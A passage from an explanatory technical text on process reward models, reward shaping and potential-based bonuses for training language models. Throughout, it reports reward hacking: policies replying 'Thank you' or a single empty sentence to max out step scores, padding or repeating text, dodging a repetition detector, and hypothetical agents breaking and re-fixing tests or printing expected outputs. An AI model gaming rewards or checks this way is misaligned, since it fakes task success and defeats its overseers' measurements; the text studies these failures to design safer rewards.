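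The remark that all eight primes are below 20 would be neutral. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a similar middle label for correct steps that add little, such as "Good job!". When Lightman and colleagues turned their labels into scores, they counted neutral steps as positive because this worked slightly better, solving 78.2% of the 500 test problems instead of 77.4%, a difference of four problems. So their PRM mostly scored correctness, although the annotators had also judged progress.

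Annotators mainly saw solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

Human labels contain mistakes too. To join the main part of the project, annotators had to match the researchers' labels on only 75% of 30 trial problems. Labelling also requires people who can follow the mathematics, and few people can do so for research-level problems.

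Both projects labelled steps based only on where the first mistake occurred, which is awkward for newer reasoning models. R1-Zero learned to recheck its steps, so a good rollout may contain an error that the model later corrects. Labels that stop at the first error give no credit for the steps that correct it, and Uesato and colleagues' rule would mark those steps incorrect.

### Labels from sampled continuations

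*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human annotators. It samples continuations from each step, as VinePPO does for its estimates. The label can be the share of continuations that pass, or "good" if at least one passes. Developers then train a PRM to predict these labels, so they need to sample the continuations only once, to build the dataset.

Step labels based on sampled continuations measure the model's chance of success from that step, even when a paper calls them correctness labels. Suppose a step is labeled "good" if any of eight continuations passes. A false step from which the model recovers 30% of the time is labeled "good" with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. A correct step in a problem so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed is labeled "bad" with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. This method therefore tends to mark correct steps as bad in hard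 problems and to miss errors from which the model can recover.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some idea of how often labels are wrong. Its researchers trained a PRM on labels from continuations, then reviewed 450 step labels in a separate test set and corrected 46, about 10%. They started from the existing labels, so they may have left some doubtful ones unchanged.

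*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) adds that sampling doesn't suit robots, which can't be put back in exactly the same position hundreds of times.

Developers can remove some labelling errors by keeping only labels on which the continuations and a judge model agree, one of several methods that Liu and colleagues describe. For logic problems, a program can label the steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the program Z3 to check whether logical inferences are valid, and also converts maths word problems into statements for the proof assistant Isabelle. Labels produced this way don't rely on guesswork, but most reasoning can't be translated into formal logic.

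### What the first PRMs achieved

Uesato and colleagues used each reward model to choose among 96 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model. The final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. Among solutions with the right answer, annotators found a reasoning mistake in 3.5% of those chosen by the PRM and 4.4% of those chosen by the ORM, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators. The ORM's predictions matched human step labels better than they matched the outcome labels it had trained on, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to their dataset.

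With more labels and harder problems, Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM clearly outperformed the ORM. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from a model based on GPT-4, and the solution the PRM chose was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of samples. On recent science and maths exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

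The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. They used their large PRM instead of annotators to supply the labels, and trained small reward models on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels still performed better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

*DeepSeek-R1*, trained without a PRM, has since surpassed these scores, with 97.3% on the same 500 problems and one attempt each. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes how PRMs have moved from right-or-wrong labels to methods that rank steps, and from maths to agents that use tools. It is often unclear whether an agent's single action is "correct", so PRMs for agents usually estimate the chance of success instead. Some newer PRMs also write out their reasoning before they score a step.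 *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) presents a design that scores a model's internal attention patterns instead of its text, on the grounds that different internal processes can produce the same words.

### Choosing an answer and training on the score

Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to rank finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Ranking is much less demanding for a PRM because the model stays the same, so its solutions resemble those the PRM learned from.

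Picking the best of 1,860 solutions makes any particular reply at most 1,860 times as likely. If the policy writes a strange reply once in a million attempts and the PRM overrates it, that reply would be picked less than 0.2% of the time. Training has no such limit, since a long run may sample the reply several times, reinforce it each time and make it the policy's usual answer.

A reward model learns from a finite set of partial solutions, but the number of possible texts multiplies with every token. As training changes the policy, the policy produces text that is less and less like anything in that set, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on such text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a move from interpolation to extrapolation.

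Even ranking can reveal a few of these errors. Lightman and colleagues found that on the easiest MATH problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, but the PRM's did not. The ORM's choices got worse because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored too highly.

A PRM that ranks solutions well can still fail as a training reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K, and it set a new best score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. Using it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem gave the right answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer. When they trained policies on this PRM's scores alone, the policies eventually learned to write things like "Thank you" instead of a solution.

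DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1 and gave three reasons for leaving them out:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels made by models may not be good enough, and people can't label at the necessary scale.
3. A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

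The researchers agreed that a PRM is good at ranking answers and guiding a search, but in their experiments its benefits during large-scale training were small compared with the computation it required. They published no figures for these experiments and said their failures don't prove the approach can't work. The first reason is weaker for agents, because each action is a natural step.

### Policies trained on step scores alone

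Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, put the third reason to a direct test. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on problems from the 2024 AIME. The reward came entirely from a PRM, and the researchers tracked accuracy separately. They tried two PRMs:

| PRM | What it scores | Reward for the rollout | Final reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
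| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | chance of success | score after the last step | above 0.8 | never above 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | correctness | lowest step score | 1.0 | fell to 0% |

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates. By then, the policy's entire solution to every problem was the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This step is useless but correct, so a PRM that detects mistakes has nothing to penalize.

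The policy trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate solutions that were usually wrong. To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase the policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rephrasing doesn't seem to reduce scores much in itself, because it lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores on ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. Better reasoning can't account for most of the remaining 57% of the gain, because accuracy stayed close to zero.

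The paper's summary combines results from the two runs when it lists rewards above 0.9, accuracy below 4% and 43% of the gain coming from style. The rewards above 0.9 come from the Qwen run and the 43% from the Skywork run.

The flat accuracy is less striking than the rising reward, because a policy this small had little chance of learning to solve AIME problems. DeepSeek's first attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model didn't meaningfully improve its AIME results, although another model of that size, specialized in maths, later reached 22.3%. Tiwari and colleagues didn't train the same small policy with a checker, which would have shown how much improvement was possible. They also didn't include an outcome reward. Even an occasional check of the final answer would have given the empty reply a zero. The runs are good evidence that these two PRMs can't safely be the only reward, but they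 don't test how PRMs work alongside a checker.

### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in a rollout, and with step scores this pays for padding. Five steps that score 0.9 each earn 4.5, while twenty such steps earn 18. The table also shows what happens if one of the twenty steps is wrong and scores 0.2:

| How the scores combine | 5 good steps | 20 good steps | 19 good steps and 1 wrong one |
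|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 | 17.3 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Summing the step scores gives a long solution that contains a mistake nearly four times the reward of a short, correct one. Multiplying the scores treats them as independent probabilities that each step is correct, so it penalizes length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that rewards each step by the logarithm of its probability of being correct. This also penalizes length, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Only the minimum score does not depend on the number of good steps.

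The rule for combining step scores makes little difference when ranking solutions. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% accuracy with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. In training, however, the policy can change how many steps it writes, so the rule can give it an incentive to write more or fewer.

Padding also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge replies and write critiques, with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated the same critique over and over. Its process reward kept rising while the reward for its final verdicts fell.

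Cheng and colleagues show how summing goes wrong even when a PRM gives negative scores to bad steps. In one nine-step solution, the first three steps only discussed how to approach the problem, and the later steps contained mistakes, which the PRM correctly scored as negative. But under summing, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores, so the opening step received +2.54 even though the answer was wrong. Training on such sums made the discussion more likely and the mistaken calculations less likely, so the policy learned to discuss problems without solving them.

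The researchers replaced the sum with an approximate minimum by multiplying each score by a weight:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

With $T = 0.1$, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the third gets 99.7% of the weight. The training program then adds up the weighted scores as usual, so the first three steps each get a credit of about 0.2 and the fourth gets almost none. In the nine-step example, where the researchers used $T = 1$, all the credits became negative, with the lowest at the first wrong step.

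With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the policy's average on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

The minimum creates a different incentive, because deleting a step can never lower it. If the weakest step scores 0.2 and the others 0.9, leaving out the weak one raises the reward to 0.9. A policy can keep deleting steps until nothing risky is left. In Cheng and colleagues' run, the policy reached this point around update 270 and began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM rated these replies highly because it scored each step without accounting for the lack of a solution afterward. The same thing happened in all their runs that used PRM scores alone. The Qwen PRM in *Reward Under Attack* also used the minimum.

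Policies can also exploit the way solutions are divided into steps. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues compared each rollout's scores with the average score per step in the other rollouts. This accidentally penalized solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step. The PRM then had no intermediate steps to score, which supports DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define.

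### Step scores together with a final check

Cheng and colleagues also combined the PRM with a checker. Of their roughly 8,000 training problems, only one in ten had an answer key. On those, the policy received the checker's reward in addition to the PRM's scores. On the rest, it received only the PRM's scores. The table gives the average over five maths benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
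|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Checker on every problem | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM only, with the minimum | 45.6% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM with the minimum, checker on a tenth | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

(For the PRM alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper gives an average of 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%.)

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as training with the checker, and it used no answer keys. But these scores come from the best version saved in each run, before the policies began to exploit the PRM. Someone without answer keys would have had trouble knowing when to stop training.

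The combination did best with all three models. Its largest lead over the checker, 5 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the least convincing because 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined policy scored 82.5% and the checker policy 60%. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the gap is nine correct answers, and the researchers sampled only one answer per problem. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the lead was about 0.6 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, the lead was smaller, at 3.8 points, but four of the five benchmarks contributed about equally.

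With step scores from the PRM, training also needed about 30% as many updates as the checker run to reach the same accuracy on MATH, although each of those updates required running the PRM as well.

When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores relative to the checker's reward, training with Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at update 365. A few updates earlier, some rollouts with the right answer had become long and highly repetitive. The checker passed them, and the PRM didn't score them low because its training data contained nothing like them. Within five updates, the policy was repeating itself on most problems. The researchers tried giving no reward to repetitive answers, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

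Another way to combine the two is to keep retraining the PRM on the checker's verdicts. PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues (2025), does this without any step labels. It trains a copy of the language model so that its log-probability for a whole rollout, compared with that of a fixed reference model, predicts whether the rollout passes. That comparison is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

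Here $\phi$ stands for the copy's parameters and $\beta$ is a constant. Each term of the sum is the reward for one token. Like SCALE's critic, the copy keeps learning from checked rollouts, so an exploit that works on it should stop working over time. The approach still depends on the checker, and the evidence that it improves on the checker alone is weak. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the PRIME model averaged 48.9%, close to the 48.3% of their own checker policy, and the two had different training data.

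Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that PRMs generally help more reliably in choosing answers than in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

Step-level rewards don't have to come from a learned model. In controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, where a program had the correct steps for every problem, rewarding correct steps reduced reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks that the policy solves by combining small program components. It argues that a PRM brings back a learned judge at each step, after checkers had replaced the one that judged the final result. Its method instead checks that each component's output matches its declared type, such as a number or a list. A program can do this exactly, without step labels. But a type check alone would accept the list 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and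 19 even if the task called for primes, because every item is a whole number.

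## Reward shaping and when it leaves the goal unchanged

Rewarding a policy for each component that passes a type check is a form of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to the task's own to speed up learning. Adding a PRM's step scores to a checker's verdict is another form. The extra rewards give the policy something to learn from before it first succeeds, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

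Suppose an agent in a simple game has 50 steps to reach a finish line 26 steps away, and scores 10 points for reaching it. An agent that moves at random almost never gets there, so the designer adds 1 point for every visit to a checkpoint two steps along the route. Running straight to the finish now scores 11 points. But an agent that moves back and forth can visit the checkpoint every second step, which scores 25 points without reaching the finish.

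Circling for half the time and then finishing earns slightly less. The agent makes 13 visits by step 26 and finishes at step 50, for a total of 23 points. If the finish were only 10 steps beyond the checkpoint, the agent could earn 30 points by circling until step 40 and then reaching the finish at the last possible step.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their description of the agent riding in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned a reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

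### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that can't cause this. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state of the task a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

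Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, which is usual for language models, the bonus is the change in potential. By the theorem, adding the bonus does not change which policies are best, whatever $\Phi$ the designer picks.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses along one attempt. For three steps and $\gamma = 1$, they are

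$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For $N$ steps and any $\gamma$, the same cancellation gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The policy can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because $s_0$ is the state before it acts. If $\Phi(s_N)$ is 0, the bonuses therefore change the total reward of every attempt from $s_0$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's average reward changes by that amount too, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

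In the game, let $\Phi$ be 1 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the checkpoint pays 1 point and stepping off it costs 1:

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | With 1 point per visit | With the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs straight to the finish | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Circles until step 26, then finishes | 10 | 23 | 10 |
| Circles for all 50 steps | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus on steps will, in some tasks, make a worse policy score highest, so a designer who uses one needs to know something more about the task.

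*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when $\gamma$ is below 1, an agent can receive a bonus at every step of a loop. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Phi = -10$ everywhere, the bonus is 1 point per step. The theorem still holds because the discounted bonuses in an endless attempt add up to 10 for every policy, including those that loop.

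### The end of an attempt

The last row of the table depends on the designer counting the potential as 0 wherever an attempt ends. The circling agent is back on the checkpoint when time runs out at step 50. If it earned the usual 1 point for that last arrival, it would keep the point, because it never steps off again.

Keeping the potential at the end of an attempt can distort the total reward by much more than 1 point. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an attempt can end in a good state or a bad one. The good state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad state has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 1$ and a starting potential of 0, the total reward is 110 for ending in the good state and 1,000 for ending in the bad one.

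Setting the final state's potential to 0 solves the problem, because the last step then takes back the bonuses the attempt has collected. Leaving out the final step's bonus would not be enough, since the states just before the two ends could have equally misleading potentials. The final potential is also set to 0 when an attempt runs out of time, but the same state keeps its usual potential in any attempt that passes through it without stopping.

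### How a poor potential misleads

The theorem describes which policies are best, not how quickly training finds them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied the effect on learning in Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Adding the bonuses has exactly the same effect on learning as leaving them out and adding $\Phi$ to the starting estimates. The bonuses can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good those starting estimates are. If the estimates are too low, the learner may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the task just to find the goal.

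The ideal potential $\Phi$ is the reward that the best policy would go on to earn from each state. For a task with a pass/fail check, this equals the best policy's chance of success, so crediting steps with changes in the chance of success is close to shaping with the ideal potential. Developers rarely know that chance in advance, but they can improve $\Phi$ as they learn more. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training.

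In practice, training stops long before it reaches the best possible policy. A potential that is high near a dead end that looks promising may steer the policy there for the whole run, even though unlimited training would have corrected this.

The theorem also implies that shaping won't correct faults in the task's own reward. If the best way to pass a test suite is to print the expected outputs, that remains the best way after shaping.

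### Shaping for language models

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. Each new token makes that text longer, so the policy can't circle back to an earlier state within an attempt. But it can earn more by adding steps if every step gets a positive score, as with summed PRM scores. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that repeated bonuses favour longer attempts and delay the ending.

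An agent's environment can return to an earlier state even though its text can't. Suppose a coding agent earns a point each time a failing test starts to pass. It can earn more points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test, much like the bicycle going in circles. If the agent also loses a point whenever a passing test starts to fail, this cycle earns nothing overall.

The theorem allows any function of the state as a potential, so a judge model's score for the text so far would qualify. The training program would have to add only the changes in that score to the reward, then subtract their total at the end. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) puts language-model feedback into this form. The paper contrasts this approach with two earlier systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes the code for a dense reward. Those rewards lack the theorem's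 guarantee and can change the best policy if the code is wrong.

Bonuses in the protected form have no effect on the update in standard GRPO, a problem the older theory didn't have to consider. GRPO adds up the rewards in each rollout and compares the totals within a group. The bonuses shift all the totals for a prompt by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. If all eight rollouts fail, their totals are still equal, and the model still learns nothing from the group.

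Such bonuses are useful only if the training program gives credit to individual steps. It could credit each step with all the rewards that follow it. The later bonuses then cancel, leaving the final result minus the current potential, which can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. Or it could credit each step only with its own bonus, which can teach the policy something before its first success. But then the bonuses don't cancel, and the policy learns to do whatever $\Phi$ rewards.

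### When a small bonus takes over

An ordinary bonus can do harm even at a very low weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards, as with the one overrated reply in the rubric example. If all eight rollouts fail and one has a slightly higher progress score than the rest, that rollout gets the same large advantage whether the bonus has a weight of 0.1 or 0.01.

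*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the weight cancels in this way whenever every attempt in a group fails and the bonus accounts for most of the differences between attempts. The agents it studied predicted their next observation and earned a bonus for changes in prediction accuracy. The bonuses cancelled over a whole attempt, as in the theorem, but training still collapsed.

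Two of the theorem's conditions did not hold. The potential depended on the policy's predictions as well as the state of the task, so a policy could raise it by choosing actions with easily predicted results. The training program also compared individual steps by their own rewards, using up to 200 steps from about four attempts, so the bonuses for an attempt's steps could dominate the updates even when their total was small.

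According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), leaving out the division by the standard deviation can prevent the collapse, and so can dropping groups in which every attempt fails. But dropping those groups discards the ones that most needed a denser reward.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) finds a similar problem with bonuses for short answers. Adding such a bonus to the task reward means the policy can get a higher reward by writing less, even if it learns nothing about the task. The paper instead multiplies the task reward by the bonus, so a short wrong answer receives a reward of 0. This is sensible for controlling length, but it can't help with a problem that no attempt solves, because every attempt receives a reward of 0.

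### Progress scores from a judge model

Most of the dense rewards that researchers have recently reported as successful lack the form that is guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score how well an attempt is going, on a scale with 20 levels. It averages the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, whereas an ordinary judge would return the most likely level. If the model gives 12 and 13 a probability of one half each, the score is 12.5. On coding tasks, the ordinary judge tied 26.7% of pairs of attempts, and the averaged score tied none.

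Kwok and colleagues tested the score as a training reward for a robot policy in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. After each attempt at a task with a ketchup bottle, a judge model looked at ten frames and gave each a progress score $\rho_t$ between 0 and 1. Training then used the reward

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \lambda\rho_t,$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the simulator's own reward and $\lambda$ was 1. Over five runs per method, training without the progress scores took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate. The final success rate was 76% with the scores and 69% without them.

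The theorem doesn't cover this reward, because it gives points for the level of progress at every step rather than for the change in progress. If progress rises evenly, a successful attempt of 20 steps collects about 10 points before discounting, and one of 40 steps collects about 20. By default, the program added these points only to successful attempts, which stops a robot from collecting them by staying near the goal indefinitely. The reward still favours slow successes over fast ones, and the success rate alone wouldn't show whether a robot had learned to take longer than necessary.

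*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) rewards a robot for the discounted change in its estimated progress and uses the same cancellation to prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

Kwok and colleagues also checked whether their scores rise as an attempt goes on. For coding agents, the rank correlation between a step's position and its score was 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones. That is a small difference for a signal meant to measure progress, although rank correlation ignores how far the scores rise. A score that only counted steps would have a correlation of 1. An agent rewarded with such scores at every step might receive substantial reward even in an attempt that fails. Kwok and colleagues haven't tried this yet, but they suggest training over many steps of an agent's work for future research.

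Their experiment with mathematics gave each whole solution one score. Qwen3-8B wrote 16 solutions to each MATH problem, and a judge model compared their reasoning in pairs. The program standardized the resulting scores within the group, multiplied them by 0.1 and added them to the reward for a correct answer. Training reached the same accuracy with about 10% fewer updates, averaged over three runs.

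This bonus isn't protected either, because the solution keeps it at the end, but its low weight limits the risk. Among 16 standardized scores, the highest and lowest can be at most about 5.7 apart, or 0.57 after weighting. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer in the same format can never overtake it. In groups with no right answer, the judge's preferences decide almost everything, whatever their weight. Kwok and colleagues added the score partly for such groups, where the checker gives no help.

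### Sub-goals for search agents

A search agent may need to find several facts before it can answer a question. For example, to find out where the architect of the oldest bridge in a film director's home town studied, the agent has to identify the town, then the bridge, then the architect. A checker that scores only the final answer gives no reward for these intermediate steps.

Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, reward these intermediate discoveries. They used DeepSeek-V3 to mark the sub-goals in 18,000 training questions and to give them weights that add up to 1. The reward for an attempt is

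$$R = R_{\text{final}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{sub}},$$

where $R_{\text{final}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{sub}}$ is the total weight of the sub-goals the agent reached. If the town and the bridge have weights of 0.3 each, finding only those two earns 0.18.

Each sub-goal counts only once, so the agent gains nothing by finding the town again. The bonus never exceeds 0.3, and a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. But the agent keeps the bonus when the attempt ends, so the reward doesn't have the form that guarantees the best policy stays the same. For example, a policy that answers correctly half the time without reaching any sub-goals averages 0.5, while one that reaches all of them but answers correctly only 30% of the time averages 0.6.

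Luo and colleagues could restore the guarantee by subtracting the bonus at the end of each attempt. But they train with GRPO on the total reward, so the sub-goals would then have no effect. The bonus helps with unsolved questions only because it remains in that total.

They measured how much each part of their method contributed by leaving it out. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter agent:

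| Training | Average of seven question sets | BrowseComp-Plus (hard web research) | InfoSeek test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 46.2% | 23.2% | 47.8% |
| Without sub-goal rewards | 44.9% | 21.4% | 44.5% |
| Without hints | 45.8% | 20.1% | 42.1% |
| Without fine-tuning first | 38.4% | 10.2% | 32.5% |

The sub-goal rewards improved all three measures slightly. The difference on BrowseComp-Plus is about 15 of 830 questions, which could be due to chance. On the two harder tests, it helped more to give prepared search queries as hints to agents that had found no answer after five turns. Fine-tuning on successful attempts before reinforcement learning helped most. Hints and fine-tuning both make success more common, so training depends less on sub-goal rewards as a substitute for it.

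*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) rewards search agents without choosing sub-goals. After every search, a second model tries to answer the question from the evidence so far, and the search agent receives the change in that answer's reward. These changes add up to the reward for the final evidence minus the reward at the start. Although the potential isn't 0 at the end, the goal stays the same because the remaining term is the search agent's own final reward. The method requires generating and scoring an extra answer after every search.

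### Faster learning or a safer reward

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that every added reward gives the policy something else to exploit. A single pass-or-fail reward is harder to game, and it leaves the policy free to find methods that nobody thought to reward. However, the policy learns more slowly, and it learns nothing if no attempt succeeds.

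How much risk to accept from a shaping bonus depends on how often the policy already succeeds. On problems it solves fairly often, the checker supplies a usable signal, and saving 10% of updates doesn't justify adding a new way to earn reward without solving the problem. If the training method can credit single steps, a potential-based bonus is reasonable for these problems, since a mistake in $\Phi$ slows training but doesn't change the goal.

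When no attempt solves a problem, the designer may have to accept a bonus that the policy could game. The bonus is safer if a program can check what earns it, and if it is too small to lift a wrong answer above a right one. The designer can also make it temporary. The programming experiment with a sudden late breakthrough first rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched to pass or fail. After such a switch, the policy no longer gets any reward for a trick that collects partial credit without solving the problem.
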